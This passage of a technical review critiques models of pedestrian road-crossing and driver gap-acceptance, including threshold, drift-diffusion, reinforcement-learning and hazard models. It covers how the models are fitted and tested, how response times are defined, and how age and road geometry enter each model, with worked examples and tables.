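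The threshold model failed at 25 mph with gaps of 2 and 3 seconds, where people crossed sooner than it predicted. Tian and colleagues suggest that pedestrians may take a low speed as a sign of yielding. In both conditions the second car had also begun to brake before the first one had passed, so people could have seen it yielding when they made their first decision. Early braking can't be the whole explanation, because the second car also braked that early in the 2-second gaps at higher speeds, where the model's predictions matched people's behavior.

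The best-fitting tau-dot threshold was −0.44, close to the theoretical −0.5, which Tian and colleagues take as support for a perceptual threshold. The experiment can't test this well. Because every car stopped 2.5 metres short, tau-dot jumped from −1 to −0.47 when braking began, at all three speeds, so any threshold between those values would separate early from late crossings at that same moment. Tau-dot reached −0.44 at a distance of about 23 metres, 1.1 to 1.5 seconds after braking began, so a rule based on distance or a fixed delay would divide the crossings in much the same way.

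### A model fitted to another experiment

The comparison also favours the threshold model, because Tian and colleagues fitted its parameters to these data and tested it on the same data. They took the drift-diffusion model's parameters from *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions* (Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues, 2021). Pekkanen and colleagues fitted most of those parameters to an experiment in which 20 people wore a headset, faced one car at a time and pressed a button to cross. They then applied the model to 40 of the people in the Leeds simulator and re-estimated only one of the original parameters, so Tian and colleagues are only partly right that the estimates came from the data set used in the comparison.

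That parameter sets when the pedestrian treats the first car as having passed. Its value changed from 0.14 seconds after the car reached her to 0.33 seconds before, because people facing a second car set off early. The table in the 2025 paper lists roughly the old value. If the simulations used it, the simulated pedestrians started gathering evidence about 0.4 seconds late. This would worsen the fit most for long gaps, where most people set off at once and where the model did worst. However, Pekkanen and colleagues also found that the model spread crossings out too much with the new value, so a late start can't account for all of the misfit.

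The drift-diffusion model therefore faced something close to a held-out test, while the threshold model did not. The drift-diffusion model's two matches out of 12 show that parameters from a headset experiment transfer poorly to people who actually walk, but not that a threshold describes pedestrians better than accumulating evidence does. Comparing the two fairly would require fitting both models to some of the conditions and testing them on the rest. The network was trained on the Leeds data, so poor transfer from another experiment can't explain its poor performance, but it was a plain network and a more elaborate one might do better.

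This weakness is common. In a review of 28 publications on accumulation models in traffic, Bontje and colleagues found that most did not test their models beyond the data used for fitting. They also found that accumulation models don't consistently outperform other kinds of models.

### How a flash of the headlights enters the evidence

The model by Pekkanen and colleagues has one boundary, for crossing, and no boundary for a decision to wait. Evidence A changes as

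dA = (s − 1.84A)dt + noise

where s is the input from the approaching car. The second term makes old evidence fade, so that it loses half its weight in about 0.4 seconds. The input depends on a "generalized TTA", in seconds:

TTA + 0.75 × (distance / 13.9 − TTA) + 0.59 × (tau-dot + 1) + 0.94 × display

The second term is based on the assumption that pedestrians expect cars to travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and judge a car's arrival time partly from its distance. Distance has a weight of 0.75, three times that of the true TTA. The third term is zero at constant speed and grows as the car brakes. The last term is 0.94 when an external display on the car is active and zero otherwise.

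The evidence tends towards crossing when the generalized TTA is above 1.64 seconds. When the car in the first table has no display, its generalized TTA falls from 3.3 seconds at the start of braking to 1.3 seconds at 5 metres, then rises to 2.5 seconds at 3 metres. This fall and rise lets the model produce both peaks without switching from one cue to another.

The display was three quick flashes of the headlights as the car began to brake. Twenty people, who had not been told what it meant, saw it in half of their yielding trials. The model treats it as equivalent to an extra 0.94 seconds of TTA at any speed or distance. The braking term adds 0.3 seconds when braking begins and exceeds 0.94 seconds only once the car is within 4 metres.

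Although the boost is fixed, the model correctly predicts that the flash saves more time when gaps are short. With long gaps, many people have crossed before the flash, and s levels off as the generalized TTA grows, so extra seconds add little. Pekkanen and colleagues point out that a fixed boost does not account for a display being harder to see from further away. The boost value also applies only to headlights. A slowly pulsing light band in the same experiment had a much smaller effect, and the researchers left it out of the model.

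The braking term clearly improved the fit to the headset data, so pedestrians seem to respond to braking beyond its effect on TTA. A similar term did not help for the left-turning drivers in the nudging study. Pekkanen and colleagues caution that people may use another visual cue that changes along with tau-dot. Tzigieras (2025) also considers the mechanism unclear and compares two candidates, tau-dot and direct perception of deceleration.

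### Should one set of parameters cover every situation?

Pekkanen and colleagues used one set of parameters for all approaching cars and varied the drift with the traffic. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Theisen, Schießl and colleagues (2024) compared seven drift-diffusion models in *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions*. They showed 135 people videos of cars approaching at a constant 20, 40 or 60 km/h, with a TTA of 2 to 8 seconds. Participants pressed one key to cross and another to wait, so both decisions had response times.

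Three of the models came from the 2022 left-turn study, and each used a single set of 6 or 8 parameters for all 21 combinations of speed and TTA. The other four were conventional models with constant drift. Theisen and colleagues fitted these separately to each combination, using 3 to 5 parameters each time, so each model had 63 to 105 parameters in total.

The preferred model depended on the criterion. The separately fitted models could achieve a lower mean squared error, which is unsurprising with so many parameters. Some also did better on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds 2 points per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds about 9 points per parameter with this many trials. The penalty for a model with 105 parameters is therefore about 190 points larger than for one with 8 parameters on AIC, but almost 900 points larger on BIC.

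An AV couldn't use the separately fitted models, because they have no parameters for a car at 50 km/h, but they are a useful benchmark for the shared models. Their fitted drifts varied with the traffic as the shared models assume, so the gap in accuracy suggests that the shared models misrepresent how other parameters depend on the traffic. One of these may be the starting bias, which Theisen and colleagues allowed in two of the separately fitted models but set to zero in all three shared ones. They suggest that people build up evidence very quickly from their first view of the car's distance. A shared model whose bias depends on that distance would allow a fairer comparison.

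### A pedestrian who learns to cross

Another approach is to specify what a pedestrian can see and wants, and have a computer work out how she should behave. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a simulated pedestrian learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. "Bounded optimal" means that her behaviour is the best possible given her limits, in this case noisy vision.

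The model combines features of three of the five families. It has an agent with goals, like an agent-based model, its account of perception comes from cognitive science, and a neural network learns to make the decisions. Unlike the network that Tian and colleagues trained, this network doesn't learn to imitate recorded decisions. The researchers need recorded decisions only to estimate quantities such as how noisy each person's vision is.

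*Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier, simpler model. The simulated pedestrian judges a car's distance from its angle below the horizon, so the same small error in the angle causes about four times as much error in the distance when the car is twice as far away. A Kalman filter combines the readings, and every 0.1 seconds the pedestrian chooses to go or wait. She gains 200 points for crossing safely, loses 200 if the car hits her, and loses a little for each moment she waits.

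With perfect vision, the simulated pedestrian immediately accepted every gap from the headset experiment, even those of 2.3 seconds, because it was just possible to cross in time. With noisy vision, she accepted more gaps when the time to arrival (TTA) was longer and, at the same TTA, when the car was faster. This suggests that the speed effect may be a sensible response to imperfect vision. Researchers had described it as a bias in human judgement.

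This conclusion depends on the rewards and the training. The researchers added 1-second gaps, which are too short to cross without being hit, to stop the simulated pedestrian from learning to go every time. With noisy vision, the pedestrian may reject a 2.3-second gap because it could be a 1-second gap. Its caution therefore probably depends on how often the researchers include 1-second gaps in training.

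The 2024 version adds yielding cars and a dislike of looming. It reproduces the effects of TTA and speed, and people in the model also cross earlier in front of a yielding car when it approaches more slowly or stops further away. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) lets the driver learn too. In a doctoral thesis on this line of work, Wang reports that two such learners developed yielding and smooth speed adjustments similar to those in real traffic.

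These models, from studies led by Yueyang Wang, cover only simple crossings. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Ruofeng Wang, Ebel and colleagues, September 2026) extends the approach to busy roads with several lanes. Its simulated pedestrian can stop, walk, run or step back, and chooses again every 0.3 seconds. The pedestrian tracks up to two vehicles per lane and uses a Kalman filter to estimate their acceleration as well as their speed, so it can respond to braking.

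They tested the model for ten behaviours known from studies of people, including hesitating at the kerb, accepting shorter gaps after a long wait, turning back, and crossing lane by lane in dense traffic. All ten changed with the traffic in the expected direction. With yielding cars, the model reproduced both patterns from the 2024 study, although its exact crossing times differed from people's. Most of the comparisons cover only the direction of an effect, so we don't know how well the model would do on a test like the one Tian and colleagues used.

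The model runs in CARLA, a simulator that developers use to test AVs. Vehicles hit the simulated pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 episodes, compared with 23.3% of 2,000 for CARLA's built-in pedestrian. On a new map the rate rose to 9.5%, and further training there reduced it to 8.2%. Vehicles hit real pedestrians far less often. The model's rewards may partly explain the difference. The simulated pedestrian gains 40 points for reaching the other side, loses 120 for a collision and loses 12 for waiting a full minute. If it would otherwise wait at the kerb for the whole minute, it scores better on average by crossing, even at a collision risk of roughly 30%.

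The simulated pedestrian's training also matters for tests with AVs that yield. The cars in CARLA braked for traffic lights and queues, but the researchers had switched off yielding to pedestrians so that the simulated pedestrian could not rely on it. When they continued the training in slower, lighter traffic where cars yielded more, she hesitated less, ran less and stepped back less often. A developer testing such an AV would therefore first need to decide how much yielding the simulated pedestrian should be trained to expect.

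## Following a changing gap and predicting when the driver moves

The models described so far differ in how much of a vehicle's approach they use. Some measure the gap only once, usually when it opens. Others recalculate from the current scene at every step. A few also keep earlier evidence, so what a driver saw a second ago still affects what she does now.

Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left and could face either of two AVs. The first is 40 metres away and holds its speed at 8 m/s, so its TTA is 5 seconds. The second is 42 metres away at 12 m/s, with a TTA of 3.5 seconds, and brakes at 4 m/s² for one second. At the end of that second, both AVs are 32 metres away, travelling at 8 m/s, with a TTA of 4 seconds.

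A logistic model that uses the opening gap, like Farah and Toledo's, gives the driver facing the first AV a higher chance of going, because that gap opens at 5 seconds rather than 3.5. A model that recalculates, like Mertens and colleagues' network or SUMO's rule, gives the same result for both scenes after one second. In a drift-diffusion model, the earlier gaps still affect the prediction. If the drift is TTA minus 4 seconds, the driver facing the first AV has by then gathered about 0.5 units of evidence for going, and the driver facing the second has gathered about 0.3 units against it (ignoring noise). If both are still undecided, the first driver is closer to setting off.

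Some models use past data without accumulating evidence for a decision. The Kalman filter in Stefansson and colleagues' model combines earlier readings to estimate where the oncoming vehicle is now, and trajectory predictors use past positions to estimate how a vehicle is moving.

### From a chance of acceptance to a response time

A model can follow a changing gap by recalculating, but recalculating alone doesn't predict when the driver moves. Suppose a logistic model gives a driver a 10% chance of accepting a gap, and a programmer reruns it ten times a second, drawing a random decision each time. The simulated driver then has a 65% chance of crossing within one second (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With two reruns a second, the chance is only 19%. The result depends on how often the model is rerun because the simulation applies the 10% at every rerun, although it was the chance of accepting the gap as a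 whole.

A discrete-time hazard model directly estimates the hazard, which is the probability that a driver sets off during a short slice of time, given that she hasn't already. If the hazard is the same in each of ten slices and the total chance of setting off is 10%, the hazard is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% per slice.

Researchers can fit such a model with ordinary logistic regression by rearranging the data. With slices of a tenth of a second, a driver who sets off after 0.8 seconds contributes eight rows, seven coded 0 and the last coded 1. A driver who never goes contributes a row of 0 for every slice until the gap closes. Each row contains the gap at that moment, and the hazard in slice t is

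hₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aₜ + b × TTAₜ)))

The term aₜ depends on the time elapsed, so the model can learn that hardly anyone reacts immediately. The rest follows by multiplication:

P(still waiting after slice t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

P(sets off in slice t) = hₜ × P(still waiting after slice t − 1)

The next table uses invented values and half-second slices, with b = 1 and aₜ = −8 in the first slice and −6 afterwards. An AV appears 80 metres away, travelling at 16 m/s, and either holds its speed or brakes at 4 m/s². The table gives TTA at the start of each slice.

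| Time | TTA, steady AV | Hazard | Still waiting | TTA, braking AV | Hazard | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 s | 5.0 s | 5% | 95% | 5.0 s | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5–1.0 s | 4.5 s | 18% | 78% | 5.2 s | 31% | 66% |
| 1.0–1.5 s | 4.0 s | 12% | 69% | 5.5 s | 38% | 41% |
| 1.5–2.0 s | 3.5 s | 8% | 63% | 6.1 s | 51% | 20% |

The model predicts that within two seconds, 37% of drivers go in front of the steady AV and 80% go in front of the braking one. Of the drivers who go, 40% set off after the first second when the AV is steady and 58% when it brakes. A regression can therefore meet the first two requirements.

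The hazard model still keeps only the elapsed time from earlier moments. In the earlier example with two AVs, it would give both drivers the same hazard after one second. An analyst could add the average TTA so far as another input to bring the model closer to an accumulator. Drivers also differ in boldness, and because bold drivers leave early, the hazard among those still waiting falls even if nobody has become more cautious. A random effect for each driver can allow for this. To predict rejections as well, the analyst can estimate a second hazard for turning back.

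Traffic researchers already use duration models, though often for intervals other than gap acceptance times. Maji, Mohan and colleagues (2024), in *Hazard-based overtaking duration model for mixed traffic*, modelled how long overtaking takes once it is under way, using 117 overtakings by 28 drivers on a rural highway in India. Bella and Gulisano (2020), in *A hazard-based model of the motorcyclists' overtaking duration*, did the same for motorcyclists and found that passing several vehicles at once lengthened the manoeuvre by 31%. *A hazard-based duration model to quantify the impact of work related distraction* models how quickly 51 taxi drivers braked in a simulator. The same method would work for the time until a driver accepts a gap.

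### Do people carry evidence forward?

A hazard model or a threshold would be enough if people responded only to the current scene. A threshold model and a model that adds up the cue over time make different predictions when the cue grows, as looming can. Suppose looming starts at zero and grows at a steady rate r. A driver who responds when looming reaches a threshold θ does so after θ/r seconds. A driver who responds when the accumulated looming reaches A does so after √(2A/r) seconds. If looming grows four times as fast, the first driver's response time falls to a quarter of its earlier value and the second's falls to half.

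The 2026 review by Bontje and colleagues found seven publications that compared accumulation with a fixed threshold. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement, and one favoured the threshold. The five are weaker support for accumulation than five independent model comparisons would be. Only three fitted both kinds of model to the same data, while the other two compared patterns by eye. Two of the five also used the same data set, and the other three share an author.

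Those five studies cover braking, car following and steering. Of the seven, only the pedestrian study by Tian and colleagues is about gap acceptance, and it did not test the two models on equal terms, so the question remains open for gap acceptance.

Researchers have also tested accumulation by removing it from larger models. According to the review, only versions of the Commotions model with both accumulation and noisy perception reproduced the two peaks in pedestrians' crossing times. When Schumann and others removed accumulation from their 2026 model of collision avoidance, simulated drivers responded much faster than real ones. These results show that the models need something that delays responses, though a different source of delay might also work.

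Ten of the 28 publications tested an accumulation model on data not used to fit it. Four predicted withheld observations, three applied the model to an independent data set, and four predicted a withheld condition (one publication did two of these). Bontje and colleagues disclose that 23 of the 28 publications share an author with their review. They used the same criteria for all the publications, but they were largely assessing work from their own field, and one person did most of the initial screening.

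### A regression that beat an accumulator

One of the five publications that favoured accumulation also contains a counterexample. In *Using perceptual cues for brake response to a lead vehicle*, Xue, Markkula and colleagues (2018) had 46 people follow a car in a driving simulator. The car braked nine times, at 2, 4 or 6 m/s² from a range of speeds, and they measured response time from when its brake lights came on to when the driver braked. Excluding cases in which the driver was more than 3.5 seconds behind left 336 responses.

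They first compared threshold and accumulator models. Fitting the models to every individual approach would have taken too much computing, so they used one average looming curve for each of the nine situations and kept only the 133 responses close to those averages. With the better of two looming measures, the threshold model had an AIC of 494 and the accumulator had 427 (lower is better). Treating the brake lights as extra evidence in about three-quarters of cases reduced the accumulator's AIC to 424. The threshold model responded too late when looming grew slowly and too early when it grew fast, as we would expect if drivers accumulate looming.

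They then compared the best accumulator with a multilevel regression on all 336 responses. The regression predicts response time from the lead car's speed, deceleration and distance when its brake lights came on, plus a term for each driver. Each extra ten metres of distance added about 0.2 seconds.

| | Regression | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1304.3 | 1386.3 |
| Mean squared error | 0.12 s² | 0.18 s² |
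| Typical error (square root) | 0.35 s | 0.42 s |

The comparison gives the regression an advantage, because Xue and colleagues fitted it to all the responses on which they tested it. The accumulator extrapolated from the 133 typical cases, and some of its worst errors were for drivers following unusually closely or far behind. It also used one set of parameters for all drivers, whereas the regression had personal terms. The regression's variance estimates suggest that its error without those terms would be roughly 0.16, much closer to the accumulator's.

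Even so, the accumulator's result is poor in absolute terms. The regression explained 33% of the variation in response times. If that figure refers to the same predictions as the regression's error of 0.12, predicting the average response time for every driver would also have given an error of about 0.18. The accumulator captured differences between the nine typical situations, but on this estimate it predicted individual responses no better than the average does.

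The regression's success also shows that a model can predict response time without dynamic updating. Each lead car braked at a constant rate, so its initial speed, distance and deceleration determined what followed. If a lead car had released its brakes after half a second, the regression would have predicted the same response time, but the accumulator's evidence would have grown more slowly. An experiment has to include such changes to show whether dynamic updating improves predictions.

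### When the clock starts and stops

Response times are hard to compare across studies because researchers measure them between different events. In *A farewell to brake reaction times*, Markkula et al. (2016) say response time is usually defined as the time from the appearance of a hazard to the first evasive response. This definition works for responses to brake lights, but in overtaking no events mark the start and end of the decision as clearly.

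Suppose the last car of an oncoming platoon passes a driver who wants to overtake. She sees the next oncoming car 0.4 seconds later, accelerates hard at 1.5 seconds and crosses the lane divider at 2.1 seconds. Three published definitions give three response times for this one manoeuvre:

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi and colleagues (2020) | Last platoon car passes | Car crosses the divider | 2.1 s |
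| Sevenster and colleagues | Oncoming car becomes visible | Car crosses the divider | 1.7 s |
| Mohammad and colleagues (2024) | Oncoming car becomes visible | Acceleration exceeds 3 m/s² | 1.1 s |

A constant difference matters little because a drift-diffusion model can absorb it in the non-decision time, but a difference that depends on the decision is a problem. Rejections were 0.7 seconds slower than acceptances in the experiment by Sevenster and colleagues, but 1.15 seconds slower in the 2024 experiment by Mohammad and colleagues, which used the same end point for rejections and an earlier one for acceptances. The gaps and speeds also differed, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the different end point. As in the nudging study, a difference in measurement may appear as a starting bias if the model has one non-decision time for both outcomes.

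Because the measured response time ends when the car crosses the divider, it can also depend on the car's speed. A driver one metre from the divider who steers towards it at an angle of 3 degrees crosses it after 2.4 seconds at 8 m/s but after 1.6 seconds at 12 m/s. Her measured response time is 0.8 seconds shorter at the higher speed, even if she decided equally fast. Sevenster and colleagues measured a decrease of 0.09 seconds for each extra metre per second, or about 0.4 seconds over the same range, so geometry could account for the whole decrease. However, faster drivers may steer more gently, which would reduce the effect.

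This matters for the speed-dependent starting bias in M6, which Mohammad and colleagues preferred partly because it made acceptances faster at higher speeds. The bias also improved the fit to the 2024 data, where acceptances ended with acceleration, so the lane divider can't be the whole explanation.

Discarding implausible response times also changes the results. In 2024, Mohammad and colleagues removed 225 responses shorter than 0.5 seconds and 29 longer than 4 seconds from the timing analysis. Some of the short responses may have come from drivers who had decided before the oncoming car appeared, which is the behaviour a starting bias should describe.

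The start is even less certain on real roads. Sevenster and colleagues point out that a driver may be checking her mirror when the oncoming car comes into view, so she starts judging the gap after the timing has begun. Some slow "rejections" may also be overtakings that drivers began and then abandoned. Bontje and colleagues warn that different definitions of the start can lead to different conclusions about the decision process.

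### Which ratings survive

The 2023 ratings by Mohammad and colleagues hold up for some families but underrate others. The revised ratings use the same scale.

| Family | Dynamic updating: 2023 | Revised | Response time: 2023 | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | no | indirect | no | indirect |
| Agent-based | yes | yes | indirect | indirect |
| Cognitive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Logistic | no | no (indirect as a hazard model) | no | no (indirect as a hazard model) |
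| Machine learning | indirect | yes | no | indirect |

The ratings for agent-based and cognitive models stay the same. The ratings for logistic models also stay the same for the standard model, which has one row of data per gap. The ratings for algorithmic models rise because of rerun thresholds and the model by Stefansson and colleagues, and the ratings for machine-learning models rise because of Mertens and colleagues' network and the trajectory predictors.

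The cognitive family's "yes" for dynamic updating also needs qualifying for overtaking. The 2024 drift-diffusion model uses the oncoming car's changing speed but holds the driver's own speed at its initial value. In Sevenster and colleagues' experiment, drivers' speed changed by about 4 m/s more during decisions to accept a gap than during decisions to reject one. With 240 metres between the vehicles and a closing speed of 40 m/s, an extra 4 m/s cuts the TTA from 6 seconds to 5.5, which the model does not account for.

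## Driver age, gender and road geometry in each family

The third requirement is that a model can account for driver traits and road geometry. Its importance depends on how strongly these factors affect what drivers do, and researchers disagree about that.

Many studies of junctions find that younger drivers accept shorter gaps, according to the literature review in *Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2022). Some studies find that men accept shorter gaps than women, while others find no difference. Studies also disagree about whether faster traffic on the main road shortens or lengthens the gaps that drivers accept.

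Yan, Radwan and Guo (2007), in *Effects of major-road vehicle speed and driver age and gender*, had drivers turn left at a stop sign in a simulator. Older drivers, especially older women, were the most conservative, which Yan and colleagues interpret as compensation for reduced driving ability. These drivers were also the most vulnerable, so waiting for a longer gap does not guarantee a safer turn. Crash risk was higher when traffic on the main road was faster.

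### Two studies on real roads

Llorca, García and colleagues (2013), in *The Influence of Age, Gender and Delay on Overtaking Dynamics*, drove a car slowly along four roads near Valencia, Spain, and recorded the drivers who overtook it. A second person in the car noted each driver's gender and estimated their age by eye. These are the averages for 148 overtakings, adjusted for whether the driver had slowed down to follow first:

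| Overtaking driver | Overtakings | Accepted gap | Time in the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 23 | 12.6 s | 6.2 s |
| Man over 30 | 94 | 12.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Woman under 30 | 16 | 13.0 s | 7.5 s |
| Woman over 30 | 15 | 11.1 s | 6.8 s |

Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on the accepted gap. Young men overtook about 1 second faster than older men, but the women showed no such difference.

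Llorca and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of age on gaps. Their standard errors imply that the true difference between younger and older men could be as large as about 3 seconds in either direction. They also recorded only drivers who overtook, so the most cautious drivers are missing. Their result is therefore compatible with the shorter critical gaps that Farah and Toledo found for younger drivers.

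Age and gender may also interact. Karimi, Boroujerdian and colleagues studied Italian and Iranian drivers on a two-lane rural road and found that overtaking became more frequent with age among men and less frequent with age among women. A regression with only separate terms for age and gender can't represent this pattern, so it also needs an interaction term.

Li and colleagues used recordings from the cars of 150 people going about their everyday driving in Washington State and North Carolina. On 466 trips, the drivers turned out of a minor road at one of about 60 T-junctions. They met 1,170 gaps, and the main regression covers the 785 that lasted between 2 and 12 seconds. Its coefficients imply these shifts in the critical gap:

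| Factor | Shift in critical gap |
|---|---|
| Driver has only just arrived at the junction | +1.3 s |
| Left turn instead of right turn | +0.9 s |
| Minor road skewed to the left instead of at a right angle | +0.9 s |
| Shared left-turn lane in the middle of the main road | +0.9 s |
| Light rain or fog | +0.6 s |
| Other vehicles queuing on the minor road | −1.1 s |

Age is not in the table because none of the nine regressions retained it, and none tested gender. The random forests gave age 5.5% of the total importance in one scenario, 2.8% in another and under 2% in the other seven. With about 30 inputs, the average share is around 3%. Importance scores don't show whether older drivers accept longer or shorter gaps.

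This is weak evidence that age has no effect. Drivers under 25 met about 11 gaps each and drivers over 64 met about 7, so the two groups probably faced different traffic. One junction supplied 271 of the gaps, and the regressions have no term for the individual driver.

How people drove after accepting a gap did vary with age. In left turns, drivers over 64 accelerated at 1.06 m/s² on average, compared with about 1.3 m/s² for younger drivers. At those rates, the older drivers would take 4.3 seconds to cover 10 metres from a standstill, and the younger drivers 3.9 seconds. These times are rough because the older drivers at first accelerated about as hard as the others, then eased off partway through the turn.

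In the left-turn regression, the critical gap fell by 0.9 seconds with each extra through lane on the main road, whereas the US design manual known as the Green Book adds 0.5 seconds per extra lane because the driver has further to go. The regression omits traffic volume, and roads with more lanes usually carry more traffic, so the lane coefficient may partly reflect busier roads rather than the lanes themselves.

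The effect of the shared left-turn lane is just as puzzling. The lane lengthens the critical gap in the main regression, but when Li and colleagues estimated the critical gap for left turns directly by maximum likelihood, it was 6.0 seconds with the lane and 6.6 without. The lane also lengthened the critical gap for right turns by 0.6 seconds, although drivers turning right don't use it. Li and colleagues suggest the lane makes the junction more complex or distracting. But they kept any factor that was significant at the 10% level, and with about 30 candidates, around three factors with no real effect could pass that test by chance.

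### Where a factor enters each family

All five families have somewhere to put these factors. The table compares the 2023 ratings by Mohammad and colleagues with revised ones:

| Family | Where the factor enters | 2023 | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | An input to the rule, such as gender in Rossi and colleagues' fuzzy model or junction shape in SUMO | no | yes |
| Agent-based | The agent's travel time, safety buffer, payoffs or risk threshold | indirect | yes for geometry, indirect for drivers |
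| Cognitive | Drift, decision boundaries, starting bias or non-decision time | indirect | indirect |
| Logistic | A coefficient | yes | yes |
| Machine learning | A feature, which the trained model may use or ignore | yes | yes |

A "yes" means that researchers can add the factor easily, but the fitted effect may not hold on another road. For geometry, agent-based models are easier to apply to a new road. In Zohdy and Rakha's model, a car takes 2.3 seconds to cover the 9 metres to the conflict point. At the same acceleration, another lane of 3.6 metres adds 0.4 seconds, close to the Green Book's figure. An engineer who instead applied the lane coefficient from the left-turn regression to a wide but quiet road would expect bolder drivers there, probably wrongly.

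The same model could represent older drivers by their slower acceleration, which would lengthen the critical gap by about 0.4 seconds if their safety buffer stayed the same. Whether the buffer does stay the same depends on how people behave and can't be derived from physics.

### Three older drivers with the same critical gap

Suppose a younger driver has a critical gap of 5 seconds and an older driver has one of 6. A logistic model represents the difference with one coefficient. In a drift-diffusion model, it could have several causes:

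1. A higher critical value. She needs to see a longer gap before the evidence favours going at all.
2. More caution. She judges gaps as the younger driver does but wants more evidence before she commits.
3. Slower movement. She takes half a second longer to press the pedal and half a second longer to cross, and she allows for both.

A simplified model without noise shows how these differ. Let the drift be the current TTA minus θ, where θ is the TTA at which the evidence favours neither option. If a car at constant speed appears with a TTA of T, the evidence after t seconds is

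(T − θ)t − t²/2

The second term appears because TTA falls as the car approaches. The evidence peaks at (T − θ)²/2 and then declines, so the driver goes only if that peak reaches her boundary b. This gives

critical gap = θ + √(2b)

decision time = (T − θ) − √((T − θ)² − 2b)

The response times below add the non-decision time, and all the values are invented:

| Driver | θ | b | Non-decision time | Critical gap | Response at 7 s | Response at 9 s |
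|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 4 s | 0.5 | 0.4 s | 5 s | 0.57 s | 0.50 s |
| Older, higher critical value | 5 s | 0.5 | 0.4 s | 6 s | 0.67 s | 0.53 s |
| Older, more cautious | 4 s | 2 | 0.4 s | 6 s | 1.16 s | 0.82 s |
| Older, slower movement | 5 s | 0.5 | 0.9 s | 6 s | 1.17 s | 1.03 s |

The three older drivers accept exactly the same gaps when the car holds its speed. With a 7-second gap, the driver with the higher critical value can be told apart by response time, but the other two respond almost equally late. Those two differ only at the longer gap, because stronger evidence shortens the time a cautious driver takes to decide but not the time it takes to move a foot. Telling all three apart in an experiment therefore requires measuring response times at several gap sizes.

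If an AV brakes so that its TTA stays at 4.5 seconds, the cautious driver gathers enough evidence after 4 seconds and goes, but the other two older drivers never gather enough to go.

Response times alone still can't distinguish slower uptake of evidence from greater caution, because in this simplified model a driver who takes in evidence a quarter as fast behaves exactly like one whose boundary is four times as high. With noise, their choices differ. The driver with the higher boundary becomes more consistent, while the driver with weaker evidence accepts some short gaps and rejects some long ones.

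### What ageing does to the parameters

Psychologists have used the drift-diffusion model to study ageing in laboratory tasks, such as judging whether a screen is bright or dark. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, combined the results for 1,503 people, with average ages of about 21 in the younger groups and 70 in the older ones. They express each difference in standard deviations, so that 1 means the average older adult is one standard deviation above the average younger adult:

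| Parameter | Older minus younger |
|---|---|
| Non-decision time | +1.67 |
| Distance between the boundaries | +0.73 |
| Drift in perceptual tasks | −0.61 |
| Drift in memory tasks | −0.33 |
| Drift in deciding whether letters form a word | +0.62 |

Older and younger adults differed most in non-decision time, but older adults were also more cautious. The age difference in how fast they took in evidence depended on the task, and older adults were faster when the task used words.

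Judging a gap is most like the perceptual tasks, but the age difference in drift varied a lot across those tasks. The true differences had a standard deviation of about 0.85 around the average of −0.61, so we would expect older adults to have the higher drift in roughly a quarter of such tasks. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias for all three parameters, so the averages may be inaccurate.

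Comparing people of 21 and 70 shows little about the ages in between. In *Mental speed is high until age 60*, von Krause, Radev and Voss analysed cross-sectional data from 1.2 million people and found that mental speed stays high for most of adult life, although responses begin to slow long before mental speed declines. If that holds for driving, a 45-year-old's slower responses would come mainly from more caution or longer non-decision time, and a model in which drift falls steadily with age would be wrong.

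Some of this research now uses driving simulators. Bontje and colleagues left several of these simulator studies out of their review because the studies relate the model's parameters to the person or the task but not to the traffic situation. In one, Ratcliff and Vanunu (2022) compared younger and older adults on three tasks. In the first task, people steered around the car ahead when its brake lights came on. In the other two, they steered left or right depending on whether a pattern contained more black or more white pixels.

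Older adults responded more slowly to the brake lights, made more errors with the pixels, and had lower drift in the fitted models. When the driving environment was more demanding, they also had narrower boundaries in the pixel tasks, which Ratcliff and Vanunu interpret as compensation for slower decisions. Narrower boundaries imply less caution, whereas the meta-analysis found extra caution, so a modeller can't assume that older drivers have wider boundaries.

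Neither the meta-analysis nor Ratcliff and Vanunu's study fits a model to gap acceptance. The brake-light task has only one possible response, and the pixel task has nothing to do with traffic. Neither task includes a gap that closes while the driver decides, which is the feature that matters most here.

### Why cognitive models are still "indirect"

The existing data don't suit fitting a gap-acceptance model to drivers of different ages, which is the obvious next step. The drivers in the 2022 left-turn experiment and the nudging study were all under 35. Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications, 14 of which fitted one set of parameters to all participants together. They point out that such parameters need not describe any individual. Studies combining age with a changing gap were eligible for their review, but none of the main findings they list concerns age or gender.

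Hierarchical estimation is a compromise between pooling everyone and fitting each driver separately. It assumes that each driver's parameters vary around a group average, and it estimates the average, the spread and the individual values together. The average can depend on age. For driver i's boundary, for example:

bᵢ = c₀ + c₁ × ageᵢ + uᵢ

Here c₁ is the effect of age, and uᵢ is the driver's personal deviation, as in the mixed logistic models described earlier. The method pulls an uncertain individual estimate towards the average for that age. In the simplest case,

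estimate = average + w × (driver's own value − average), where w = S² / (S² + E²)

S is the spread between drivers, and E is the standard error of the driver's own value. Suppose the average boundary is 1.2, S is 0.3, and one driver's own data give a value of 2.0. If E is 0.4 because she made few decisions, w is 0.36 and the estimate is 1.49. If E is 0.1, w is 0.9 and the estimate is 1.92.

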